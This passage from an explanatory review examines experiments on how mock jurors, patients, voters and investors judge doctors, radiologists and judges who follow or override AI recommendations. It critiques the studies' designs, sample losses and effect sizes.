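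Price and colleagues read the law as holding the doctor who accepted the 4,500 mg recommendation liable and protecting the doctor who rejected it. Participants leaned the other way, rating the doctor who accepted it half a point higher. This doesn't show that the legal reading was wrong, because a judge can decide a case for the doctor before any jury hears it if nobody disputes that the doctor gave standard care. Jurors' opinions matter most when expert witnesses disagree about what standard care was, and the story labelled one dose as standard, which removed that disagreement.

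### The same story three years later, in two countries

Tacconelli and colleagues, including all three original researchers, repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023 and extended it to Germany. Malpractice cases there have no lay jurors, and judges appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide the case, so German doctors are the closest equivalent to an American jury. The researchers recruited doctors from four university hospitals and a sample of ordinary German adults, so they could check whether any difference came from nationality or profession.

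| | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took part | 2,060 | 2,291 | 2,283 | 387 |
| Analysed | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |
| Standard advice: accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard advice: rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| *Gap* | *1.90* | *0.71* | *0.51* | *0.72* |
| Nonstandard advice: accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
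| Nonstandard advice: rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| *Gap* | *0.54* | *0.13* | *−0.14* | *0.28* |

(The paper prints the doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

In all four samples, people thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it, and they did not significantly penalise a doctor for accepting nonstandard advice rather than rejecting it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the original finding has held up over time. The American averages kept the same order, but the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank by almost two thirds, mostly because participants judged the doctor who rejected the AI less harshly.

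The legal incentive to accept AI advice weakened between 2020 and 2023, even though AI became much more familiar. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that it would grow as AI spread, because they thought people's sense of what is reasonable depends partly on what is common. The weight that participants put on the AI's advice fell from 1.22 points to 0.42, and the weight they put on standard care fell from 0.68 to 0.29. If Americans had merely become less impressed by AI, the weight on standard care should have held steady. Participants in 2023 may instead have been more lenient with doctors in general or paid less attention to the details of the story.

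Tacconelli and colleagues analysed 1,202 of the 2,291 Americans who took part, dropping 48% for failing attention checks or not finishing. The 2020 experiment lost 34%, although that figure covers only people who had completed the survey. The researchers fixed the exclusion rules in advance, so they could not have picked the ones that gave the best result. But the findings describe the more careful half of the sample, whereas real courts don't dismiss every juror who misremembers a fact. Uneven losses between the versions are a risk here too, although the results held after adjustment for demographics and attitudes to AI.

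Tacconelli and colleagues also describe the ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as equivalent, though "no large difference" would be a fairer description. They tested whether the true difference probably lay within a margin they treated as negligible, and they set that margin generously, at half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). The main American result, a 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice, has a d of about 0.44 and would fall within it. For German doctors, the data are compatible with accepting nonstandard advice being rated up to 0.67 points higher than rejecting it.

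### Do German doctors follow both?

Tacconelli and colleagues say that the follow-both model best describes all three of their samples. It fits the Americans' ratings well, but the German adults' ratings less well. The Germans rated the doctor who gave standard care and followed the AI's advice clearly highest. The model implies that the doctor who did neither should be clearly lowest, but they rated the other three doctors similarly, between 4.73 and 4.94. They also gave more weight to standard care (0.33 points) than to the AI's advice (0.19), while the Americans did the reverse.

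The claim is weakest for German doctors. The follow-both model, as Tobia and colleagues defined it, predicts that the gap in ratings between accepting and rejecting the AI's advice will be larger for standard advice than for nonstandard advice (an interaction), and that the doctor who accepts standard advice will be rated highest. Among the German doctors, the interaction was not statistically significant (P = 0.23), and they rated the doctor who accepted nonstandard advice 6.07 and the one who accepted standard advice 6.03. Their ratings clearly depended on whether the doctor had accepted the AI's advice, as the follow-AI model predicts.

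There is a reasonable defence of the follow-both reading. The doctors' interaction was not much smaller than the Americans' (0.44 points against 0.58), but there were only 248 doctors, about 62 for each version of the story, and the researchers acknowledge that they missed their recruitment target. A sample that small would detect an interaction of the American size only about one time in three, so it can't separate the two models. The doctors also gave high ratings, and averages above 6 on a seven-point scale leave little room for standard care to add anything. When the AI's advice didn't count in favour of the doctor being judged, standard care seemed to help (5.79 against 5.31), though that difference could be chance (P = 0.10).

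These doctors may also differ from the experts German courts appoint. They were unpaid volunteers at academic hospitals with a professional interest in the topic, and may have had less specialist knowledge and courtroom experience than those experts. On average, they rated the fictional doctor 0.67 points higher than American adults, while German adults rated the doctor 0.19 points lower than Americans. The doctors' leniency therefore seems to come from their profession rather than their nationality.

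### The patient always comes to harm

Every version of the chemotherapy story ends in harm, so advice that the doctor accepted always looks wrong and advice that the doctor rejected always looks right. Tobia's participants may therefore have given 1.22 points for following the AI because they think doctors ought to follow a state-of-the-art tool, or because they were punishing doctors who rejected correct advice. On the path model of blame, these doctors had a greater capacity to prevent the harm, so people could blame them more without having any special respect for AI. The same correct advice from a human colleague might produce the same gap, but neither experiment included a human adviser.

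Tobia and colleagues noticed that participants gave their two highest ratings to doctors who had followed wrong advice, and took this as a sign that patients may not be strongly averse to algorithms in medicine. The ratings don't establish this, because participants judged the doctor, and someone can forgive a doctor for trusting a faulty tool while disliking the tool. Medical Economics wrongly describes the experiment as showing that jurors approve of following a *correct* recommendation, when every recommendation the doctor accepted ended in harm.

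Mock jurors hear only about cases that went wrong. This matters less for predicting verdicts, because the same is true of real jurors, but it matters a lot to a doctor deciding what to do. The doctor's legal risk is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of losing the lawsuit if harm occurs, and the experiments measure something close to the second number. Suppose a doctor is fairly sure that an AI's advice is wrong. Following it would harm 4 patients in 100, and a jury would find against the doctor 30% of the time. Rejecting it would harm 2 in 100, and a jury would find against the doctor 50% of the time. Rejecting the advice is then slightly safer legally (a 1.0% risk against 1.2%) and harms half as many patients, even though jurors judge it more harshly.

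Neither chemotherapy experiment included a doctor who had no AI. The difference in how jurors judged doctors who accepted the AI's advice and doctors who rejected it could therefore mean that following an AI protects doctors, that overriding one exposes them, or both. For the same reason, as both teams point out, the experiments can't show whether buying an AI would raise or lower the risk to a hospital's doctors.

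### Radiologists who miss what an AI finds

Bernstein and colleagues included that comparison in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. They recruited 1,334 American residents aged 18 to 89. Of these, 652 read about a missed brain bleed, and the other 682 read about a missed chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer, where delayed treatment led to the patient's death. All of them answered one question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff, the patient or family who sued.

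The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The control version had no AI. In the others, an AI either found the abnormality or missed it, as the radiologist had. When the AI had missed the abnormality, some participants also learned that its false omission rate, the share of its "clear" results that are wrong, was 1%. When it had found the abnormality, some learned that its false discovery rate, the share of its flags that are wrong, was 50%. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for each version.

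| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the abnormality, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the abnormality, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

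When the AI found a bleed that the radiologist had missed, the share siding with the patient rose by almost 17 points compared with no AI, to 72.9% (P = 0.01). In the cancer case it rose by 13.5 points. When the AI missed the abnormality too, the radiologist did no better than with no AI, since the differences of 6 and 2 points were well within chance. In the later workflow experiment, new participants read the same bleed story about a radiologist who read the scan once, and 74.7% sided with the patient, so the penalty for missing what the AI found seems reliable for this story.

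The chemotherapy experiments left open whether jurors penalise doctors for rejecting an AI or reward them for following it. Among these jurors, overriding a correct AI hurt the radiologist, and making the same mistake as the AI gave no reliable protection. If the same is true of chemotherapy, the gap that Tobia and colleagues found is mostly a penalty for rejecting the AI. This result also reverses the order that Price and colleagues expected, in which following the AI's advice would become a defence well before rejecting it became a liability. The comparison isn't exact. Price and colleagues were thinking of an AI that recommends unusual treatment, whereas a radiologist who misses a bleed hasn't chosen to depart from standard care, and could have made the same mistake without the AI.

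A difference of 17 points between individuals could become a larger difference between juries. If a court picked twelve people at random from those who read the bleed story, at least seven would favour the patient 56% of the time with no AI and 92% of the time when the AI had found the bleed. The 92% would fall to 36% if they also knew that half of the AI's flags were false. These figures describe how jurors lean before deliberation, which might change their views. Many courts also require more than a bare majority.

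### Why an AI's error rates matter

When a condition is rare, far fewer than 90% of the warnings from a 90% accurate AI can be right, though someone who hears that figure will probably assume that 90% of them are. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a brain bleed. Its AI flags 90% of the scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the scans without one (its specificity).

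| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| AI passes the scan as clear | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the AI's 140 flags, 95 are false alarms, a false discovery rate of 68%. Of the 860 scans it passes, 5 show a bleed, a false omission rate of 0.6%. Most of the flags are wrong because there are 950 healthy scans and only 50 with a bleed, so wrongly flagging a tenth of the healthy scans produces more flags (95) than catching nine tenths of the bleeds (45). In court, the patient's lawyer could truthfully say that the AI catches nine bleeds in ten, and the radiologist's lawyer that two in three of its flags are false.

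Both rates also depend on how common bleeds are. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had a bleed, the same AI would raise 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, a false discovery rate of 31%. If only 10 had one, the rate would be 92%. So a rate measured at a specialist stroke centre could mislead jurors about a radiologist working where bleeds are rare. The rates Bernstein and colleagues chose are plausible for a single system, since an AI that caught 82% of bleeds and wrongly flagged about 4% of healthy scans would have both if 5% of scans showed a bleed.

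A juror who already knows that the patient had a bleed knows that the AI's flag was right. The false discovery rate shows jurors how the flag looked to the radiologist at the time, as one of many that were mostly or often wrong. It works much like the expert's estimate of the prior risk in Kneer and Skoczen's experiments. In the bleed case, disclosing the rate removed the AI penalty. The share of jurors siding with the patient dropped from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was not significantly different from the share with no AI.

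The numbers also affect how much a juror should infer from the flag. A flag can count against a radiologist because it suggests that the bleed was visible. But an AI with 90% sensitivity catches nine in ten bleeds, including many that are hard to see, so a flag is only weak evidence that the bleed was obvious. A miss would be better evidence that the bleed was hard to spot, because the AI misses only one in ten. The jurors showed the opposite pattern, judging the radiologist much more harshly when the AI found the bleed but hardly more leniently when the AI missed it.

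The jurors may have had a better reason for being harsh, because the flag was also a warning. They could reasonably expect a radiologist who has been warned to take a second, careful look. How much more care a warning deserves depends on how often the warnings are false, and jurors who didn't know the rate had to guess. Bernstein thinks they guess too favourably to the AI. In Brown University's account, he says people "fall into a trap of thinking that AI is magic" and have more sympathy for a radiologist once they know that the AI makes mistakes too.

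### Do jurors use the numbers or just hear that AI makes mistakes?

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that any reminder of the AI's imperfection helps the radiologist. In a passage quoted by AuntMinnie, they argue that the idea of random error in the AI may make jurors more forgiving of the radiologist's own errors of perception. This explanation fits the 50% false discovery rate well, but it fits the 1% false omission rate less well, because an AI whose "clear" results are right 99% of the time sounds nearly perfect. Telling jurors that figure still lowered the share siding with the patient from 50% to 34% in the bleed case.

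A simpler explanation is that jurors used both numbers sensibly. If a "clear" result is right 99% of the time, a radiologist who reached the same conclusion was unlucky, and if half the flags are false, a radiologist who overrode one wasn't being reckless. If this explanation is right, telling jurors that the false discovery rate is 5% should make an overriding radiologist look worse than giving them no number. If radiologists benefit because jurors are reminded that the AI is imperfect, the same number should make the radiologist look better. Bernstein and colleagues tested only one value of each rate, and both values favoured the radiologist, so their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

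Telling jurors the AI's error rate had a much smaller effect in the cancer case. It lowered the share siding with the family by 5.6 percentage points when the AI had found the cancer and by 7.1 points when it hadn't. With about 136 people in each group, differences of that size would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. The drops are in the same direction as in the bleed case, which is some evidence of an effect, but the cancer results alone would not justify advising a defence lawyer to rely on error rates.

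The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their consequences differently. The patient in the cancer case died, and even with no AI in the story, 65% of participants sided with the family. The time available may also matter, because an emergency radiologist has to decide quickly whether a patient can have a clot-dissolving drug, while someone reading a chest scan for cancer can usually order another test. Jurors may therefore expect a flag to lead to another test even if half of all flags are false. The experiment didn't test this, which would require a version in which the radiologist orders a follow-up scan.

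### One defendant

The mock jurors in all of these experiments judged only the doctor. A juror who thought that the hospital had bought a tool with too many false alarms, or that the company had oversold it, could express that opinion only by being lenient with the radiologist, if at all. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, let mock jurors divide fault among several parties. In a real lawsuit the patient might also sue the hospital, and it isn't clear whether jurors would then judge the radiologist more or less harshly.

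Participants also heard much less than a jury would, which Xi and Shroff list as a limitation of the radiology experiment. Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors who hear opposing experts might tend to believe the one who favours following the AI. Opposing experts would be particularly important for error rates. The experiment presented the 50% figure as fact, but in court the other side would question where it came from and whether it applied to this hospital and this patient.

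Some radiologists who use these tools already worry about overriding them. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 32% were concerned about their legal vulnerability when overriding the AI, and 31% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. Only 6% agreed that they looked less carefully at scans the AI had cleared. These are self-reports, and the survey did not measure whether the worried radiologists override the AI less often.

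## Patients, voters and investors who see both verdicts

Patients who see both a doctor's verdict and an AI's learn of a disagreement before anyone knows which is right, and may have to choose a test or a treatment. Investors with conflicting advice to buy and to sell are in much the same position. Jurors hear about a disagreement between a doctor and an AI after the patient has come to harm, when they already know which was right. Voters are closer to jurors, because they usually hear about a judge's decision to release somebody only when it has gone badly.

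### Patients who learn that the AI disagrees

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Participants read the results in a health record and in a transcript of a follow-up conversation. The scan showed a small nodule in the left lung. For a 7 mm nodule, the report put the risk of cancer at 1–2% and recommended another scan in six months. For a 9 mm nodule, it put the risk at 5–15% and recommended an immediate PET-CT, a more specialised scan.

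Each participant read one of four versions. In one, a radiologist worked alone, and in another, the radiologist and the AI agreed. In the other two, they disagreed by 2 mm, enough to change the recommendation.

| What participants read | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) | Chose the immediate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: wait six months | 4.57 | 7.45 | 37.0% |
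| Radiologist and AI: wait six months | 4.55 | 7.55 | 36.7% |
| Radiologist: test now. AI: wait | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist: wait. AI: test now | 4.01 | 6.82 | 52.1% |

Participants agreed less with a radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI, by 0.56 points (d of about 0.4) compared with a radiologist working alone. They also rated this radiologist lower and were less likely to recommend him or her to family and friends (6.47 out of 10, against 7.24 for the radiologist alone). Scores did not fall when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI, or rise when the two agreed.

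Participants in the experiment marked a radiologist down without finding out whether the nodule was cancer, so hindsight can't be the only reason jurors are harsh on radiologists who override an AI. By the AI's estimate, the nodule was probably harmless.

Madanay and colleagues suggest that patients may trust an AI over a clinician when the AI detects something more. Averaging the two estimates could also explain the choices of test. Suppose a patient thinks the radiologist and the AI are equally reliable. The midpoints of the two ranges are 1.5% and 10%, which average 5.75%, within the range where the report recommended testing immediately. This patient would choose the immediate test whichever of the two recommended it, and participants did roughly the same. If anything, they gave the radiologist more weight, since 64.5% chose the immediate test when only the radiologist recommended it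 and 52.1% did when only the AI did. The radiologist's lower rating is harder to explain this way, because participants were rating the radiologist, not the test.

The finding that recommending more testing does not lower radiologists' scores is weaker than it looks. In the experiment, the radiologist who worked without an AI always recommended waiting. If people like being offered more testing, a radiologist who recommended an immediate test without an AI might have scored well above 4.63, which would mean that the AI's disagreement did lower the score.

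Some people do like more testing. Madanay and colleagues asked participants whether they tended to wait and see or take action in medical situations, and whether they preferred to do only what was necessary or everything possible. The researchers classed 650 people as maximizers, 302 as minimizers and 654 as neutral. When the radiologist wanted more testing than the AI, maximizers agreed with the radiologist 0.82 points more than neutral participants did, and minimizers agreed 0.43 points less. The overall average therefore combined two opposite reactions, and a clinic whose patients mostly dislike intervention could see a penalty that this sample did not show.

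When the radiologist wanted less testing than the AI, maximizers agreed with the radiologist 0.47 points less than neutral participants did, as expected. Minimizers agreed only 0.14 points more, which could easily be chance. Madanay and colleagues wonder whether minimizers deferred to the AI because they thought it more accurate, or whether the mention of cancer overcame their usual reluctance about testing. There may be nothing to explain, because with roughly 75 minimizers reading each version, the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish a reaction of 0.14 points from one of 0.43.

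The participants were a cross-section of American adults, few of whom would qualify for lung screening. Madanay and colleagues expect that people at higher risk would find it harder to accept a radiologist who played down an AI's warning. Like Grayson Baird, they fear that radiologists will feel pressure to agree with the AI, or even to recommend more testing than it does.

### The scapegoat argument

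Legal scholars have described a similar pressure on public officials. Harry Surden gives the example of a judge deciding whether to release a defendant whom an algorithm has scored as high risk. If the judge releases the defendant, who then commits a crime, critics can point to a precise-looking score on the record that the judge ignored. If the judge follows the score, the judge can cite it as justification whatever happens. So following the algorithm is safer, even for a judge who doubts it.

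According to this argument, the public will blame an official less for following a mistaken algorithm, because some of the blame will go to the algorithm. The public will also blame an official who overrides a correct algorithm more than one who never had any advice. Either effect would make following the algorithm attractive, and an official who expected both would have a strong reason to stop exercising independent judgement.

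Surden thinks this would be bad even apart from individual mistakes, because a numerical score seems more exact than it is, and because accountability shifts from the judge to the system and from the public sector to the private companies that build most of these systems. The concern also extends beyond courts. A school therapist told *The New Yorker* that, because of potential liability, he would be unlikely to go against an AI's assessment that a student might be suicidal.

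The mistakes the public sees judges make are also mostly releases that end in another crime. If a judge jails someone on an algorithm's advice, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended. Fear of blame would therefore push judges to follow the algorithm mainly when it recommends prison.

### A judge, an algorithm and a drunk driver

A survey can help show whether the public reacts as Surden expects. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) used a story very like Surden's, which they wrote before they knew of his. A judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both advise the judge, and the advice is either for probation (so the judge agrees) or for prison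 (so the judge overrides it). Respondents rated how much they blamed each of those involved, from 1 to 10.

The first study pooled two samples that matched the American population, one of 923 people and one of 1,842. People blamed a judge who had received advice from an algorithm slightly more than a judge who decided alone. The increase was roughly 0.8 points on the original scale, or 9% of its length, when the judge agreed with the algorithm, and roughly 0.5 points, or about 6%, when the judge overrode it.

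Respondents blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. This contradicts the claim that the algorithm shields the judge from blame. If respondents had been forced to split the blame between the two, the same opinions would have looked like a shift from the judge to the algorithm.

The claim about overriding had slightly more support, since blame rose by 6% when the judge overrode the algorithm, but it rose at least as much when the judge agreed with it. The effects of advice from the probation officer were not significantly different. Neither source's advice changed how likely respondents were to vote for the judge. So the first study found no evidence that people treat an algorithm differently from a human adviser.

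The second study repeated three of the versions (no advice, agreeing with the algorithm, overriding it) with 1,423 new respondents. The differences were in the same direction but smaller and no longer statistically significant. With about 470 people per version, the study could have missed effects as small as some of those in the first one, but it would very likely have detected an effect as large as the one Bernstein found among mock jurors. Even more people failed the attention check than in the chemotherapy experiments (60%), and those who passed may be more willing than others to consider a judge's reasons.

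In their second study, Ozer and colleagues measured how far respondents trusted seven kinds of expert. Trust made little difference to how much they blamed a judge who had no advice. When the judge overrode the algorithm, the most trusting respondents blamed the judge about 33% more than the least trusting did. When the judge agreed with the algorithm, trusting respondents tended to blame the judge less, but only slightly and not reliably. Only the most trusting respondents, a minority, blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm more than a judge who had no advice. Surden's prediction may therefore be right about some voters. A judge whose electorate trusted experts strongly would have more reason to worry about overriding the algorithm.

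The researchers also tried to explain why agreeing with the algorithm gave the judge no protection. Respondents who read that the judge had agreed were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgement, and people who thought so blamed the judge more. As one respondent commented, judges "hold the office". The researchers estimate that this belief accounted for about 66% of the effect of agreeing on blame. The explanation is plausible but has thin support, because the effect itself was too small to distinguish from zero in this sample, and they warn that the estimate isn't very robust.

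The survey may also understate the backlash Surden has in mind, because respondents read a short, neutral story on their own, while a real judge might face newspaper headlines and an election opponent who repeated the risk score in advertisements. Even if the scapegoat argument is wrong about the public, judges can still act on it. Albright suspects they do in Kentucky, where lenient algorithmic recommendations made lenient bail decisions more likely.

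### When the AI catches a mistake and the expert accepts it

Often the AI points out a mistake and the expert corrects it instead of overriding the AI, and nobody is harmed. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied how this affects people's trust. Their 157 participants played students choosing courses with an academic adviser in an online simulation. In half of the versions, the adviser at first missed that one of the courses was invalid. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book or asking an AI to verify the schedule, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically. The final schedule was correct in every version.

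In a further experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to medicine. 166 people imagined being patients and watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot with ultrasound. In half of the versions, the technician lost sight of the vein or took a poor image at two points. The corrections came from a reference book, an AI that the technician consulted, or an AI that monitored the scan. The final scan was again always satisfactory.

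Participants in both experiments rated how likely they were to use the adviser or technician again, from 1 to 7.

| Expert | How mistakes came to light | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser | AI, when asked | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| Adviser | AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |
| Technician | Reference book | 4.59 | 4.07 | 0.52 |
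| Technician | AI, when asked | 4.67 | 4.26 | 0.41 |
| Technician | AI, automatically | 6.21 | 4.86 | 1.35 |

Mistakes lowered trust in the experts in both settings. When Kim and colleagues pooled the two experiments, the expert's average trustworthiness rating was 79 out of 100 without a mistake and 68 with one. Perceived expertise, honesty and goodwill fell too. Experts who found the mistake in a book also lost trust, so these drops don't depend on an AI having exposed it.

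Trust in the AI hardly changed. In the ultrasound experiment, participants rated the automatic AI's trustworthiness at 5.36 out of 7 when it had caught the technician's mistakes and 5.14 when there had been none to catch, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ratings of the expert and the AI as a team fell in the adviser experiment but not reliably in the ultrasound one.

One possible reason the AI got no credit is that it was right in every version, so its corrections may have told participants little beyond what they already assumed. It also didn't explain its corrections or state how confident it was, so participants may have seen it as a routine step in the procedure, like a spellchecker. The experiments had only 22 to 29 people per version and could have missed a modest gain. Kim and colleagues also didn't test directly whether trust in the expert changed more than trust in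 the AI, although the difference between the two sets of results is large.

The researchers found no reliable sign in either experiment's main analysis that the way a mistake came to light changed how much it hurt the expert. In the adviser experiment, the drop was smaller under automatic monitoring (0.61 rather than 1.97), but in the technician experiment, the largest drop came under automatic monitoring. It would therefore be unwise to install automatic monitoring to protect staff reputations.

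Automatic monitoring did raise participants' ratings of the technician's expertise. Averaged over versions with and without mistakes, the ratings were 5.71 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan, 4.99 when the technician asked an AI for help and 4.61 when the technician looked in a book. Ratings of advisers did not differ in this way. Some participants commented that asking the AI made the technician seem unsure or inexperienced, while others thought it was conscientious. A technician who asked the AI was rated no lower than one who consulted the book, so the ratings give little support to the idea that asking for help is damaging.

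### Choosing between two opposed verdicts

In all of these experiments, people judged a human expert, with the AI's verdict as background. Researchers have less often asked people to decide between conflicting human and AI verdicts. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* notes that earlier research on courts has mostly avoided such direct conflicts and has produced inconsistent results about whether people prefer a judge or an AI.

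In *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025) showed 804 people with an interest in the stock market two conflicting recommendations for the same stock, side by side. One came from an AI trained on the stock's history and the other from a group of human analysts. For half of the participants, the AI advised buying and the analysts advised selling, and for the other half it was the reverse. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they intended to follow each recommendation.

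They leaned slightly towards the AI on average (3.98 against 3.73). Pal and colleagues were more interested in how people who followed the AI differed from those who followed the analysts, so they measured attitudes to algorithms, attitudes to human experts and willingness to take risks, and split the sample near the middle on each.

| Group | Intention to follow the AI | Intention to follow the analysts |
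|---|---|---|
| Favours algorithms | 4.71 | – |
| Averse to algorithms | 2.98 | – |
| Favourable to human experts | – | 4.42 |
| Unfavourable to human experts | – | 2.99 |
| More willing to take risks | 4.39 | 4.17 |
| Less willing to take risks | 3.57 | 3.28 |

People who liked algorithms intended to follow the algorithm, and likewise for experts. Pal and colleagues conclude that the link between attitude and intention holds even when the sources contradict each other. It did hold, but the similarity of the questions made that likely. A typical attitude item was that using algorithm-based recommendations for investment "is a good idea", and a typical intention item was that the participant would like to follow the algorithm's call. Participants also answered the intention items first, so anyone who had just said they would follow the AI had a reason to say that following AIs was a good idea.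 The study also can't show that the attitude caused the intention, because nobody can randomly assign people to like algorithms.

Risk-takers reported stronger intentions than cautious people to follow both recommendations, even though one was to buy the stock and the other was to sell it. Across the whole sample, the two intentions were positively correlated (0.37). Participants seem to have reported a general willingness to act on advice as well as a choice between advisers. A question that forced them to buy or sell would have better measured whom they followed.

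Pal and colleagues report that the intention to follow the AI was highest (4.80) among people who liked both algorithms and human experts, which suggests that respecting experts needn't mean distrusting machines. But this is only slightly above the 4.71 for everyone who liked algorithms, and the pattern became only borderline significant when they adjusted for different background characteristics. Willingness to take risks mattered more. Among people who liked algorithms, risk-takers scored 4.98 for following the AI and cautious people 4.24. Among people averse to algorithms, cautious people were more willing to follow it (3.09 against 2.74).

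The analysis also pooled the people whose AI advised buying with those whose AI advised selling. Madanay's results suggest that this could hide a difference, because the patients in her study reacted when the AI recommended more testing but not when it recommended less. Investors may likewise react differently to advice to sell than to advice to buy.

### An AI that approves what a person condemns

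*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, a post by the researchers, describes a study of moral judgement in which the content of the verdict mattered. They wanted a case on which people had no firm opinion, so that participants wouldn't agree with an AI just because it had said what they already thought. They chose "justified defection", which means refusing to help someone who has a reputation for not helping others. In their story, an employee refuses to help a selfish colleague, and most participants rated the refusal as neither good nor bad.

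In the first experiment, participants then read the verdict of one manager, either a person or an AI, who called the refusal good or bad. Whether the manager was human made no significant difference. Participants were somewhat less willing to accept a negative verdict than a positive one from either kind of manager.

In the second experiment, participants saw two managers who disagreed. The pair could be a human and an AI, two humans or two AIs. Participants preferred one manager only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it, and then they sided with the AI. They had no preference when the human approved and the AI condemned it.

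The researchers suggest an explanation based on motives, which they didn't measure. A human manager who approves of the refusal may seem to be endorsing revenge, while an AI that gives the same verdict seems to be applying a rule. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) offers some independent support for the idea that people see AIs this way. In its experiment with 302 people, 35% of those considering an AI that checks whether people comply with moral rules mentioned its lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those considering an AI that makes moral decisions itself.

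But the motive explanation doesn't fit the whole pattern. If approval from an AI is free of suspicion, people should also prefer the approving AI when it disagrees with another AI, and they didn't. The results would make more sense if people slightly preferred lenient verdicts, as the first experiment weakly suggests, and also slightly preferred an AI's verdict to a person's. When the AI is lenient and the human harsh, the two preferences would add up to one large enough to detect. When the AI is harsh and the human lenient, they would cancel out. With two humans or two AIs, only the preference for leniency would remain, and it may be too weak to detect. This is also a guess, and the post doesn't give sample sizes or the size of the preference, so we can't tell how strong either tendency would have to be.

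Other research also suggests that people judge an AI's verdict partly by whether they like it. In three experiments, *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found that people's reactions to such verdicts depended about as much on how well the verdicts fitted their moral and political values as on their general attitude to AI. Madanay's maximizers similarly sided with whichever party offered more testing. A measure of general trust in AI, like the one in the investment study, leaves out the effect of liking the verdict.

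### Why jurors punish an override and voters hardly do

Mock jurors penalised a radiologist for overriding an AI that turned out to be right. Patients also penalised a radiologist for overriding an AI when it was unclear whether the AI was right, but Ozer's respondents barely penalised a judge for overriding one. The studies used different scales, so comparing them starts with converting the results to Cohen's d. For yes-or-no answers, d is approximately the natural logarithm of the odds ratio divided by 1.81. In Bernstein's brain bleed case, overriding a correct AI raised the share of jurors siding with the patient by 17 percentage points. The odds of siding with the patient rose from 1.29 to 2.69, a ratio of 2.09, which gives a d of about 0.4.

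| Study | Effect of overriding the AI, compared with having none | Effect of agreeing with the AI, compared with having none |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues, brain bleed | 0.4 more liability | 0.1 less (could be chance) |
| Bernstein and colleagues, lung cancer | 0.4 more liability | None |
| Madanay and colleagues, less testing than the AI | 0.4 less agreement | None |
| Ozer and colleagues, first study | 0.2 more blame | 0.3 more blame |
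| Ozer and colleagues, second study | Smaller, could be chance | Smaller, could be chance |

On a common scale, the override penalty in Ozer's first study is about half the size of the jurors' penalty. The contrast comes partly from how the results are reported, since 17 percentage points sounds much larger than 6% of a scale. When opinion is nearly evenly split, a small change in how people feel changes many of their answers to a yes-or-no question. A standardized effect of 0.2 would move about 8 jurors in 100.

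The response scale doesn't explain the rest of the gap. The second judge study was large enough to detect an effect of 0.4 but found a much smaller one. The judge who followed the algorithm fared no better than the judge who overrode it, whereas the radiologist who overrode the AI fared clearly worse than the one who made the same mistake as the AI.

The studies also asked different questions. Bernstein asked whether the radiologist had met a duty of care, which can lead jurors to consider what a competent colleague would have done. An AI that found the bleed gives them an easy comparison. Ozer asked how much blame the judge deserved, a broader question that might also lead people to consider the judge's office and the driver, an adult who chose to drink and drive again.

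The difference in domain probably matters more. The radiologist and the AI are both trying to determine whether a scan shows blood, so if the bleed turns out to be real, the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. In a probation decision, an algorithm can estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, but the judge also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what the defendant deserves. One crash doesn't prove that the recommendation of prison was correct, because releases with a 20% risk end badly one time in five. People may therefore see a judge's override as a legitimate use of discretion and a radiologist's as a failure to see what was there.

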